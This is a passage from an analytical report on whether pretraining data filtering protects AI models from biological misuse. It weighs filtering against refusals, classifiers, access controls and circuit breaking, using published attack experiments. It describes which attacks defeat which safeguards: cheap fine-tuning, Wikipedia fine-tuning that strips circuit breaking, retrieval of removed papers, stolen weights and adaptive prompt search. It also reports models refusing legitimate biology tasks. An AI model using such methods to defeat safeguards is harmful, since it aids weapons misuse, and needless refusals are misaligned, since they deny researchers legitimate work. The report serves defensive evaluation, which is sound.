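Larger models also needed less fine-tuning in proportion to the computing used to pretrain them. This may be less bad for filtering than it sounds, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, roughly in proportion to their size, so a model ten times as large took about a hundred times as much computing to pretrain. The computing needed to attack it could rise fiftyfold and still be a smaller share of the computing used in pretraining.

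### Two seconds on one chip

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar test on models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and published the absolute numbers. They removed the documents with the most medical content until they had cut 20 percent of all tokens. The largest filtered model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did. That is about 16 papers of the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' collection. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a single H100 could do this fine-tuning in about two seconds, for a fifth of a cent.

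Glarou and Jaggi tried to improve on this by adding suppression. Once every 50 pretraining steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Token filtering without suppression raised the number only to 230,000, and applying RMU to the filtered model raised it to 150,000. Suppression did some extra damage to the model's answers on biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, but hardly affected its predictions of general text.

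Twenty times as many tokens still take less than 40 seconds on one chip and cost about four cents. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the budgets are small in absolute terms. The trend is more promising, since the advantage of suppression over plain filtering grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in their largest. If that trend continued in models hundreds of times larger, suppression might become a serious obstacle, but they don't claim that it would.

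### Removing viruses from protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Such predictions could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen, so the developers of two prominent biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data.

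The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. On viral proteins, the correlation between the largest model's predictions and laboratory measurements fell by an average of 0.12. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the drop was only about 0.02, so filtering provided little protection there to begin with.

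They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, most of which are public, until performance matched that of unfiltered models of the same size. This shows how much a successful attack costs, which the $50 attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models did not. For the largest model, matching the unfiltered model's loss on viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79. Matching its predictions of mutations took about a third as much computing, which would cost roughly $16 to $24.

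An attacker might be able to restore some of the capability that filtering removed by using only data that the filter allowed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, it got 63 percent of the way to the unfiltered model's original score on one set of viral measurements and 33 percent of the way on another.

Increasing model size from 650 million to 3 billion parameters multiplied the compute needed to restore the loss by three to six. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this compute requirement could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But even if the cost rose a hundredfold, it would be only about $5,000 to $8,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a funded group.

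Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed more fine-tuning as a share of pretraining, which they describe as contrary to Rathi and Radford's result. The two findings may be compatible, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford used more tokens for larger models, which lowers the share for those models.

### Why the estimates differ

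| Experiment | Largest model | What the attack had to restore | Fine-tuning | Rented computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Answers to biology questions | 305 million tokens, with no full recovery reported | About $50 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical articles | 0.1 million tokens | A fifth of a cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical articles | 2.09 million tokens | About 4 cents |
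| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |

The token counts in the two tests on ordinary language models differ by a factor of about 3,000, and even the larger count may not have been enough. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the filtered model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered one. But a model can get better at predicting journal articles by picking up their vocabulary, their layout and the way they report statistics. Both models had been trained on educational web pages, so a little training on journal articles could plausibly cut the filtered model's loss a good deal without teaching it much medicine.

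Glarou and Jaggi's own results give some reason for this suspicion. They continued the attack on their largest models for several times as long as the models took to match the unfiltered model's loss on text. The suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, so matching that loss doesn't establish how much medical knowledge a model has regained.

Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered baseline was also weaker. Their largest model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for O'Brien and colleagues' models. An unfiltered model that small, with so little training, has little medical knowledge, so a filtered model needs to learn less to match it. Maiwald and colleagues found that the effect of filtering on viral proteins kept growing as training went on, which suggests that short experiments understate the effect.

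The subject being filtered also matters. Rathi and Radford found that only 23 percent of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens, so a filter that discards whole documents has to leave some medicine behind or discard much of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a narrower subject and erred heavily on the side of removing too much, so their models may simply have known less about it when the attack began.

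Leaks of this kind can greatly weaken a filter. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective, though further errors mattered less. That is close to the steep decline that would undermine the case for leaky filters. It seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that the gentle filter did as well as the strict one, but keeping a document that the classifier rates as harmless is very different from keeping hazardous tokens at random. Rathi and Radford also found that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, though the model then gets worse at everything else.

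### What an attacker would have to pay for

None of these measures tests whether the model helps with a dangerous task, which is what an attacker cares about. Loss on medical articles is probably the furthest from doing so. Exam questions are closer, because a model has to produce or recognize a correct fact, but they test only recall. Maiwald and colleagues' mutation predictions are closest to real work, because they can be checked against laboratory results. Even so, the researchers say that nobody has a benchmark for converting such scores into biological risk. A protein model is also a tool for specialists rather than an adviser to novices.

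For deciding how much cost a filter adds to a chatbot, I would therefore put the most weight on O'Brien and colleagues' exam results.

The test questions cover the right subject, and a filtered model needs at least some knowledge of it to match an unfiltered model's score. The results suggest that undoing filtering takes more than ten times as much fine-tuning as undoing safeguards added after pretraining. This raises the computing cost from almost nothing to perhaps $50 or somewhat more, which would stop hardly anyone. The premise that filtering makes hazardous capability harder to obtain therefore depends on the difficulty of getting the data and on the skill needed to choose it and run the attack.

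The premise may also weaken as models improve. The largest language models in these experiments have 6.9 billion parameters and are poor by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend in favor of filtering could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses or from a handful of examples in the prompt.

Finally, an attacker can switch models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, scores 72 percent on the full WMDP-Bio exam, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Their own unfiltered model scores 53 percent and their strictly filtered one 40 percent. Someone who wanted those answers would have no reason to spend $50 repairing the filtered model when a better one is free to download. The most a filter can add to an attacker's costs is the cost of switching to an unfiltered model that is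 good enough for the purpose.

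## Which attacks does filtering stop that other safeguards miss, and the reverse?

Filtering performs best against fine-tuning. Other safeguards do better against some attacks, and filtering does almost nothing when the prompt contains the removed text. The table compares filtering with the other three layers and with circuit breaking. A dagger marks a rating based on reasoning about how the safeguard works, not on an experiment.

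| Threat | Filtering | Refusal training | Input and output classifiers | Access controls | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompting | Mostly holds | Unreliable | Stop many attempts | Limit who can try† | Mostly holds |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Gives way slowly | Fails quickly | Hold only on the developer's service† | Hold only on the developer's service† | Fails quickly |
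| Harmless fine-tuning | Holds | Often fails | Hold only on the developer's service† | Hold only on the developer's service† | Fails quickly |
| Stolen or published weights | Remains† | Remains until trained away | Gone† | Gone† | Remains until trained away |
| In-context retrieval | Fails | Weakened | May catch the added text† | Can restrict tools and sources† | Holds |
| Approved user in bad faith | Holds only if this user gets the filtered version and no documents† | Probably relaxed† | Probably relaxed† | Fail† | Probably switched off† |

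### When the weights get out

If someone steals the weights of a closed-weight model that a company runs behind all four layers, the thief is in the same position as anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Access controls and classifiers no longer apply, and fine-tuning can easily remove the refusals. Bundling the classifiers with the model's software would not help, because the thief can delete them, as Maiwald and colleagues point out.

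Some open-weight models have few refusals to undo. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task, on three biology tasks with possible harmful uses. The open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 refused very little.

Loss of the weights is therefore a common cause, a single condition that defeats several layers at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that people make 100,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Refusals, classifiers and access controls each miss 10 percent of attempts, the filter misses 30 percent, and the four fail independently, so about 30 attempts succeed. Now suppose that 2,000 of the attempts come from people who hold a copy of the weights, so the first three layers stop none of them. Without the filter, all 2,000 succeed, along with 98 of the others. With the filter, 600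 of the 2,000 succeed, along with about 29 of the others. The filter cuts the total from 2,098 to 629, which is still about twenty times the 30 we would expect if we ignored the stolen copies.

Nearly all of the filter's benefit in this example comes from stopping attackers who have the weights. A 30 percent miss rate is probably too low for them, because they can fine-tune the model and give it documents without anyone watching. If the filter misses 80 percent of their attempts, 1,629 attempts succeed in total, and the filter prevents 22 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, instead of 70 percent. Theft is still the best case for filtering, because the filter is then the only one of the four layers that takes real work to undo. On the company's own servers, the other three layers already stop 999 attempts in 1,000, so a developer might reasonably doubt that a fourth is worth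 adding.

### Fine-tuning on Wikipedia

People who download a model often fine-tune it for ordinary reasons, such as teaching it a company's internal documents, and this can unintentionally damage its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned models on biology papers as an attack, which defeated circuit breaking quickly and weakened the filter's protection slowly. To test for accidental damage, they repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles.

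Circuit breaking again failed quickly, although the new text had nothing to do with biological threats, while the filtered models' scores did not improve.

The difference probably comes from what each method does to the knowledge. Circuit breaking adds small sets of weights at several points in the model and trains them to disrupt its internal activity when it processes harmful material. The knowledge remains in the model, so any training that disturbs those weights may make it accessible again. Ordinary refusal training has the same weakness, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can remove such safeguards even by accident. A filtered model has much less hazardous knowledge to recover, and training on Wikipedia articles does not supply what is missing.

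This matters most for an attacker who has computing power but no dangerous text, because they can strip circuit breaking from a downloaded model by training it on free encyclopedia articles. A small company can also remove circuit breaking by accident when it customizes an open model, then post the result without realizing the safeguard is gone. Filtering, unlike circuit breaking, protects against that accident.

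Classifiers and access controls are not part of the model, so when a developer lets customers fine-tune a closed-weight model on its own servers, the detectors and the rules on who may use the result stay the same. The table therefore rates both safeguards as holding on the developer's service. These ratings are inferences, and the one for classifiers could be too generous, since a customer might train the model to word its answers in ways the detectors miss.

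### Persuasive prompts

A prompt can defeat a safeguard either by drawing out knowledge that the model has but does not normally display, or by getting the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Filtering helps against the first kind of attack but does little against the second.

O'Brien and colleagues tried two attacks meant to draw out a model's knowledge. The few-shot attack put 16 questions with correct answers before the real question. The other attack used software to search for a string of text that raised the model's scores on a set of practice questions. Filtered models resisted both attacks better than the unfiltered model did, especially on the exam with hidden options. Filtering did better on average than circuit breaking against the optimized strings, but circuit breaking did better against the few-shot attack.

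A separate experiment tested willingness to comply with harmful requests, using two small models that another research group had trained, one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and the other on unfiltered data. Neither the filter nor the test involved biology. With no attack, the filtered model complied with none of the harmful requests, and the unfiltered model scored 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the few-shot attack raised the filtered model's score to 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the unfiltered one. After fine-tuning, the two scored about the same.

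O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience. The models tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so this hypothesis has only limited support. If it is right, a hazard filter leaves a model just as likely to comply with an attacker's request, and developers still need refusal training to make it decline.

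Refusal training has a mixed record against prompt-based attacks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to several models from 2025, and 89.6 percent of them did not report difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure includes people who never mentioned the safeguards, so it may exaggerate how easy it was. The questions also came from biology benchmarks and were not open requests for a weapon.

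Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, refused one *ABC-Bench* task every time, even though Liu and colleagues had worded it to conceal a harmful purpose. The two Claude models also refused more than half the attempts at a DNA design task that uses a standard laboratory technique. Developers can make refusals stricter, but refusals like these would frustrate legitimate biologists.

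Classifiers can work even when the model would comply with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues accept that classifiers can greatly reduce the success of prompt attacks on closed models, but think it unlikely that they stop every attack. Pretraining filtering would then matter for the attacks that remain. Access controls reduce the number of people who can send a prompt, but have no effect on the prompt itself.

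### The missing page in the prompt

In-context retrieval is the worst case for filtering. To test it, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn 1,000 abstracts from their collection of papers containing proxy knowledge into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a nonexpert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The model being tested saw only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

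The filtered models did little better than chance on the closed-book test. On the open-book test, they nearly matched the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best answers may draw on both the prompt and the knowledge in the weights, which would explain the remaining gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, says more generally that online retrieval limits what training safeguards can guarantee.

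Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the abstract, which defeats filtering alone. Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of a subject whether the material comes from the weights or the prompt. Harmless fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking but not filtering, so each safeguard covers a weakness of the other, and this is the clearest such case in these experiments.

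The combination also made filtered models more resistant to the few-shot attack, against which filtering alone had been the weaker of the two safeguards, and to latent-space attacks, in which someone who holds the weights alters the model's internal activity while it reads a question. Latent-space attacks had been surprisingly effective against filtered models on the multiple-choice exam, but not on the exam with hidden options. The researchers suspect that the attacks taught the models tricks for choosing among visible answers. On most other tests, the combination did about as well as filtering alone, with perhaps a slight gain against fine-tuning.

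But an attacker can also combine methods. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defense they tested failed. The fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and the abstracts supply what the filter took out. Since Wikipedia articles were enough to undo circuit breaking, the attacker may not need any biology papers for the first step, and would then need only the documents for the task at hand instead of a collection of 24,000. This is a serious problem for open-weight models because someone who can do one step can usually do the other.

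On a developer's service, an attacker generally can't alter the weights, so the remaining safeguards may still stop the attack. An input classifier might catch a pasted paper more easily than a short question because it has more text to recognize. If a search tool fetches the paper, the developer has to check the tool's results as well as the user's messages. The developer can also block certain sources, but this doesn't stop a user from pasting a paper they already have. Refusals are less dependable here. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models often behaved less safely once they had retrieval tools.

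### Approved users

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could make use of the same weakness by filtering a closed-weight model and then connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The model could then retrieve the removed material for a vaccine researcher, for example.

If the trusted researcher is planning an attack, this arrangement provides everything the filter was meant to withhold. Access controls don't help, because the user has already been approved. The developer has probably also relaxed refusals and classifiers for this user and switched off any circuit breaking, because a virologist cannot work with a model that breaks down whenever the subject is viruses. No experiment in this literature tests such a user, so the whole row in the table is based on reasoning alone.

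A developer can monitor a researcher's use of a database more easily than their use of an unfiltered copy of the model. With a database, the developer can record which documents the model opens, notice an odd pattern and end the access. If someone runs the unfiltered weights on a private machine, the developer has no such record. Filtering also limits the damage someone can do with an ordinary account, because persuading the model to misbehave doesn't give them access to the database.

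### Could the attacker just read the paper?

O'Brien and colleagues originally responded to this result by arguing that a person with a search tool gains little from the model. That argument is partly right, although Kyle O'Brien no longer accepts it for AI agents.

The open-book test shows that a filtered model can answer questions from an abstract it is given. The questions were designed to be trivial for a nonexpert with the abstract, so a model that answers them saves that person a minute of reading. The test also assumed perfect retrieval, since the prompt already contained the right abstract and nothing misleading. It does not measure whether the model can find the right sources, connect them and turn them into working instructions, which is where a model might give an attacker real help.

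Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that internet search alone is not much use to most novices. They compared novices who had access to models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems. Some participants had up to 13 hours. The internet group answered about 5 percent of questions correctly, and the group with models answered over 17 percent. The study's headline figure of "4.16×" is an odds ratio, while accuracy rose a little more than threefold.

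One exception was a long virology task for which the researchers gave participants the key published paper. Participants without models scored 58 percent and those with models scored 53 percent, a difference too small to mean much. This result fits the reply that a model adds nothing once people have the right document. But the support is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, some models refused, and the models did not receive the paper that the participants did.

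A laboratory trial in 2025 gave a similar result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

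*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and finds that the models frequently gave wrong advice. It also reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If bad advice was part of the reason for the lack of uplift, we should expect the result to change as models improve. Another possible explanation, that laboratory skill can't be learned from text, would be reassuring because a better model would not change it.

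The *ABC-Bench* results are harder to reconcile with the reply. Liu and colleagues gave biologists with doctorates or similar experience up to five hours for each of three tasks. After correcting the scores for refusals, they found that every model tested outperformed the median expert on all three. When the task was to write a program for a laboratory robot, the experts averaged 20 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores. The instructions for the robot and the procedure were public, so the experts could have read them too.

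The researchers then tried the robot task in a real laboratory with an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave it the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, photographs of the robot and the starting concentrations. The model calculated the volumes, wrote the program and corrected it when the assistant passed back error messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The procedure was harmless, but the test is a clear case of in-context retrieval that goes beyond looking something up, because a person with the same kit instructions would still have had to do the calculations and write the program.

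A hazard filter might not prevent this kind of help, which depends largely on programming and standard laboratory methods that developers want to keep. A strict filter would remove some of this material, since O'Brien and colleagues' word list includes ordinary terms such as "t4 dna ligase", an enzyme that joins pieces of DNA. But a model with search could find a description of that enzyme in seconds.

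Agents are better at some parts of the work than others. In *ABC-Bench* they did worst on the task with no published method. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but benefit less from it in the laboratory.

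Developers are trying to make scattered sources easier to use. Stanford researchers built the research assistant Biomni because biomedical tools, papers and data were multiplying while discovery slowed, according to Moran in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*. A system that uses scattered sources well benefits medicine, but it also weakens a safeguard that relies on those sources being hard to use.

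So the reply holds for a single fact on a single page, but not for an agent that does work the reader could not do. It is less clear how badly the reply fails for a filtered agent, because these studies of novices and agents did not test filtering. Some of the models' advantage over search came from knowledge in their weights, and a filter might have removed part of that knowledge. An agent without the background may search for the wrong thing or fail to see which of ten papers matters. To measure this effect, researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and compare them on tasks that require several sources. The 1,000-question test can't measure it because every model receives the right page.

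## Have layered AI safeguards been found to fail independently?

Nobody appears to have measured whether a pretraining filter misses the same attacks as the other layers. Researchers have measured this for safeguards added after pretraining, and most of them fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The main exception is a pair of safeguards that work in very different ways, which gives defenders of filtering some encouragement.

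Two experiments combined filtering with a second safeguard, but neither tested whether the two fail independently. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking and reported average scores, which don't show whether the attacks that beat one safeguard also beat the other. Glarou and Jaggi describe suppression as a second layer on top of filtering, but they measured how much fine-tuning undoes the combination. They also left open whether suppression would add anything to token filtering. For now, evidence on shared failures has to come from other safeguards.

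### Three meanings of failing together

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. It tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model whose refusals are fairly easy to bypass, using 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or harmful. Two others were probes, simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, and two more checked the prompt for unnatural text. The last two were a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a procedure that scrambles a few characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the resulting answers.

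Alotaibi and Ahmed measured two ways that safeguards can fail together. An attacker may be able to get the same requests answered past each safeguard by writing a new prompt for each one, or two safeguards may miss the same prompt. They also measured how often an attacker succeeds when all the safeguards run at once, which may be what a developer wants to know. They argue that none of these three measurements can substitute for another.

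An attacker seeking the answer to one dangerous question might find one wording that gets past a classifier and another that gets past refusal training. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on that request, but each may still stop the wording that got past the other. Safeguards that fail on the same requests therefore don't necessarily fail on the same prompts. The two-layer formula depends on overlap in prompts, because every layer in a working system receives the same prompt.

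Overlap between the prompts that get past each safeguard doesn't predict success against the whole system either. An attacker can search for a prompt that gets past all the safeguards at once, and some safeguards change what the others receive. For example, the standing instruction changes the answer that the guard model checks.

### Agreement with no safeguards at all

Alotaibi and Ahmed made three runs of an automated search that took each safeguard into account. With no safeguard in place, the search succeeded on 74 percent of attempts. Five of the seven safeguards left that rate about the same. The voting procedure lowered it to 65 percent, and the guard model lowered it to 3 percent.

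Across the three runs against the unprotected model, a request that succeeded in one run usually succeeded in the others, and φ between runs averaged 0.620. These runs had no safeguards, so the agreement can't come from shared safeguard weaknesses. It comes from the model, the search, the grading and the requests, some of which are easier to get answered than others.

Leaving out the guard model, the 15 pairs of safeguards had φ between 0.488 and 0.646, but no pair was distinguishable from the baseline of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Only five pairs exceeded that baseline, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind it differed from one another by up to 0.094. The φ values therefore do not by themselves show that the safeguards have the same blind spots.

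Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the role of difficulty by adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. The average φ among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so request difficulty accounted for 71 percent of the association. Difficulty accounted for only 34 percent on a second model, Llama 2, which refuses much more readily. The estimates for Llama 2 are rough because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests.

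Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern, but the multiplication rule still doesn't hold. The baseline shows only that we can't attribute the pattern to the particular pairing, and that swapping one of these safeguards for another would probably not help much.

The guard model's failures were only weakly correlated with those of the other safeguards (φ between 0.01 and 0.11), but it missed too few attacks for this to be good evidence of independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works best on weak safeguards, which developers have the least reason to rely on.

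### What gets past the whole stack

The table compares three ways of estimating how often an attack succeeds against several of these safeguards on Vicuna. The multiplied figures are products of the individual success rates. The overlap is the share of requests that succeeded in separate searches against every safeguard in the set. The last two columns give Alotaibi and Ahmed's success rate against the assembled set and the rate against its strongest safeguard alone.

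| Safeguards | Multiplied | Overlap | Assembled | Strongest alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both text checks | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One probe and the standing instruction | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| One text check and the voting procedure | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

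For the six safeguards without the guard model, the multiplication rule predicted that 14 percent of attacks would succeed, but 57 percent did. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the overlap and the assembled result to interactions among the safeguards. For the pairs, chance failures in the search could explain most of the gap. A request counts toward the overlap only if it succeeds in two separate searches, and either search can fail by chance. A search against the model with no safeguards succeeds on 74 percent of requests, but by the two-layer formula, two such searches would both succeed on only about 67 percent. This seven-point difference is about the size of the gap for the pairs.

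The results on harmless requests are better evidence of interaction between safeguards, because those requests didn't involve a search. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the requests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. A developer who tests layers separately can therefore underestimate how often the combined layers will refuse legitimate requests.

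Measuring whether safeguards miss the same prompt is harder than it sounds. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts past every safeguard. A φ of 1.000 normally means that two safeguards share every weakness, but one text check and one probe had that value because neither blocked anything, so both passed along whatever the model answered.

The Llama 2 result was misleading in the opposite direction, making the safeguard look more protective than it was. One probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those attacks would have failed against the unprotected model anyway. Interpreting either result required knowing whether the same prompts succeeded without a safeguard.

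### When the attacker changes method

A different attack, in which a language model read the replies and rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard model 19 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the previous attack. It did so with only about a thirtieth as many prompts per request.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81 percent of these attempts still failed. But the same attack failed 78 percent of the time with no safeguard, so the guard model may have stopped very little that would otherwise have worked. The comparison is approximate because the attack searched for prompts separately in each case. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have thought the guard model was nearly sufficient by itself.

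In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that attacking a pipeline stage by stage succeeded 71 percent of the time on a set of harmful requests where ordinary attacks never succeeded.

### Two judges, or a judge and a rulebook

The best evidence that different kinds of safeguards can fail almost independently comes from a study without an adaptive attacker. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as a command to delete a database, before they run. The test set had 1,119 actions, including 560 that were dangerous enough to block. Four of the five safeguards were judges, meaning chat models instructed to approve or block each action. The fifth was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text without using a language model.

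Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed about 1.1 percent of the actions, or about 6. They both missed 5.2 percent, or 29. The rule list alone missed 13.4 percent, more than either judge. But the rule list and one of these judges both missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

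Each judge missed 59 dangerous actions. Of the 59 that one judge missed, the other judge caught 30 and the rule list caught 52. The rule list was therefore the better safeguard to pair with a judge, even though it was less accurate, as in the earlier choice between a leaky filter and a second classifier.

Yang summarizes such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the typical miss rate of the actual ones, that would give the observed joint miss rate. For the two judges, we need the n for which 0.105ⁿ = 0.052:

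n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

The two judges therefore protect about as well as 1.3 independent layers. When the layers have different miss rates, Yang uses their geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product. For the rule list and the judge, this is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, which gives about 2.1 independent layers. The result exceeds 2 because the pair did slightly better than independence predicts.

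The measure can mislead when miss rates differ a lot. If the invented filter, which misses 30 percent of attacks, catches nothing that the invented classifier misses, the joint miss rate is the classifier's own 10 percent, and the formula gives ln(0.10) / ln(0.173) ≈ 1.3. That value would mean that the filter adds nothing, whereas for the two judges it means that adding the second one halves the misses. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result.

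A safeguard can also improve without making the combined safeguards more effective. When Yang added rules about cloud computing, the rule list's miss rate fell from 13.4 to 10.0 percent, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The same could easily happen with a pretraining filter. A developer might make the filter stricter and lower the model's WMDP-Bio score, but gain no protection because the classifiers already stopped the attacks that the stricter filter would prevent.

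### How far does unlikeness go?

Other work supports the idea that similar safeguards share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges from seven model families carried about as much information as 2 to 2.5 independent votes, though they were judging ordinary language, not safety. In Yang's study, using judges from different companies did not solve the problem either. Pairing a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the others worked about as badly as pairing judges from a single company.

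*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compared two kinds of detector on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. One was an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the conversation, and the other was a probe on the protected model's internal activity. The scores of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and averaging a probe's score with a classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two classifiers. Jerry Wei, whose doubts about filtering opened this debate, is a lead author.

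A probe helped at Anthropic, while neither probe did much for Alotaibi and Ahmed on Vicuna, but both the probes and the tests differed. Alotaibi and Ahmed searched for prompts that would beat each probe, while the comparison at Anthropic reused attacks that people had already written. Anthropic later tested a complete system with a probe and a classifier against live attackers. In about 1,700 hours, the attackers found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence for the complete system, but we can't tell from it how much of the result came from the probe and classifier not sharing errors.

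Yang also formally tested whether the rule list and the judges fail independently, after first setting a limit on how strong an association could be and still count as negligible. The estimated associations were near zero, but each of the four pairs of rule list and judge had only a handful of joint misses, so the estimates were too uncertain to show that any pair fell within the limit. Yang concludes that "independence was not established."

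The result was also weaker on unfamiliar material, a set of risky commands from another research team. Every safeguard missed most of them, and the failures within each pair of rules and judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. An attacker who knows the rules can also write a command that matches none of them, which Yang did not test.

### What carries over to filtering

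Pretraining filtering differs from these other layers because it doesn't involve inspecting the attack. If the rule list worked well alongside the judges because it was unlike them, filtering should also work well alongside classifiers.

Differences between safeguards are a reason to test whether they fail independently, but they can't replace the test. The seven safeguards around Vicuna looked quite different from each other, and researchers could have given plausible reasons for each pair to fail separately. Yet their failures were associated, and most of that association came from the difficulty of the requests.

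Filtering should help in a way that the seven safeguards could not, because it makes requests that depend on specialized facts harder to fulfil. If the classifiers mostly miss those requests, filtering will prevent the attacks that still succeed. If they mostly miss requests that look like ordinary science and can be answered with only ordinary science, the filter will fail on the same requests as the classifiers. We don't know which case is closer to the truth.

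A filter can also change how well the next layer works. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unfiltered chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. When they had replaced medical tokens in the pretraining data with placeholders, the model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. When they had instead removed whole documents, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

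This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a filter and refusal training both separately and together. Rathi and Radford did not attack the resulting models, so the study doesn't give a joint miss rate. But it means that a developer can't measure refusal training on an unfiltered model, measure the filter separately, and combine the two figures, because the refusals may have a different miss rate once the filter is in place.

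### The missing experiment

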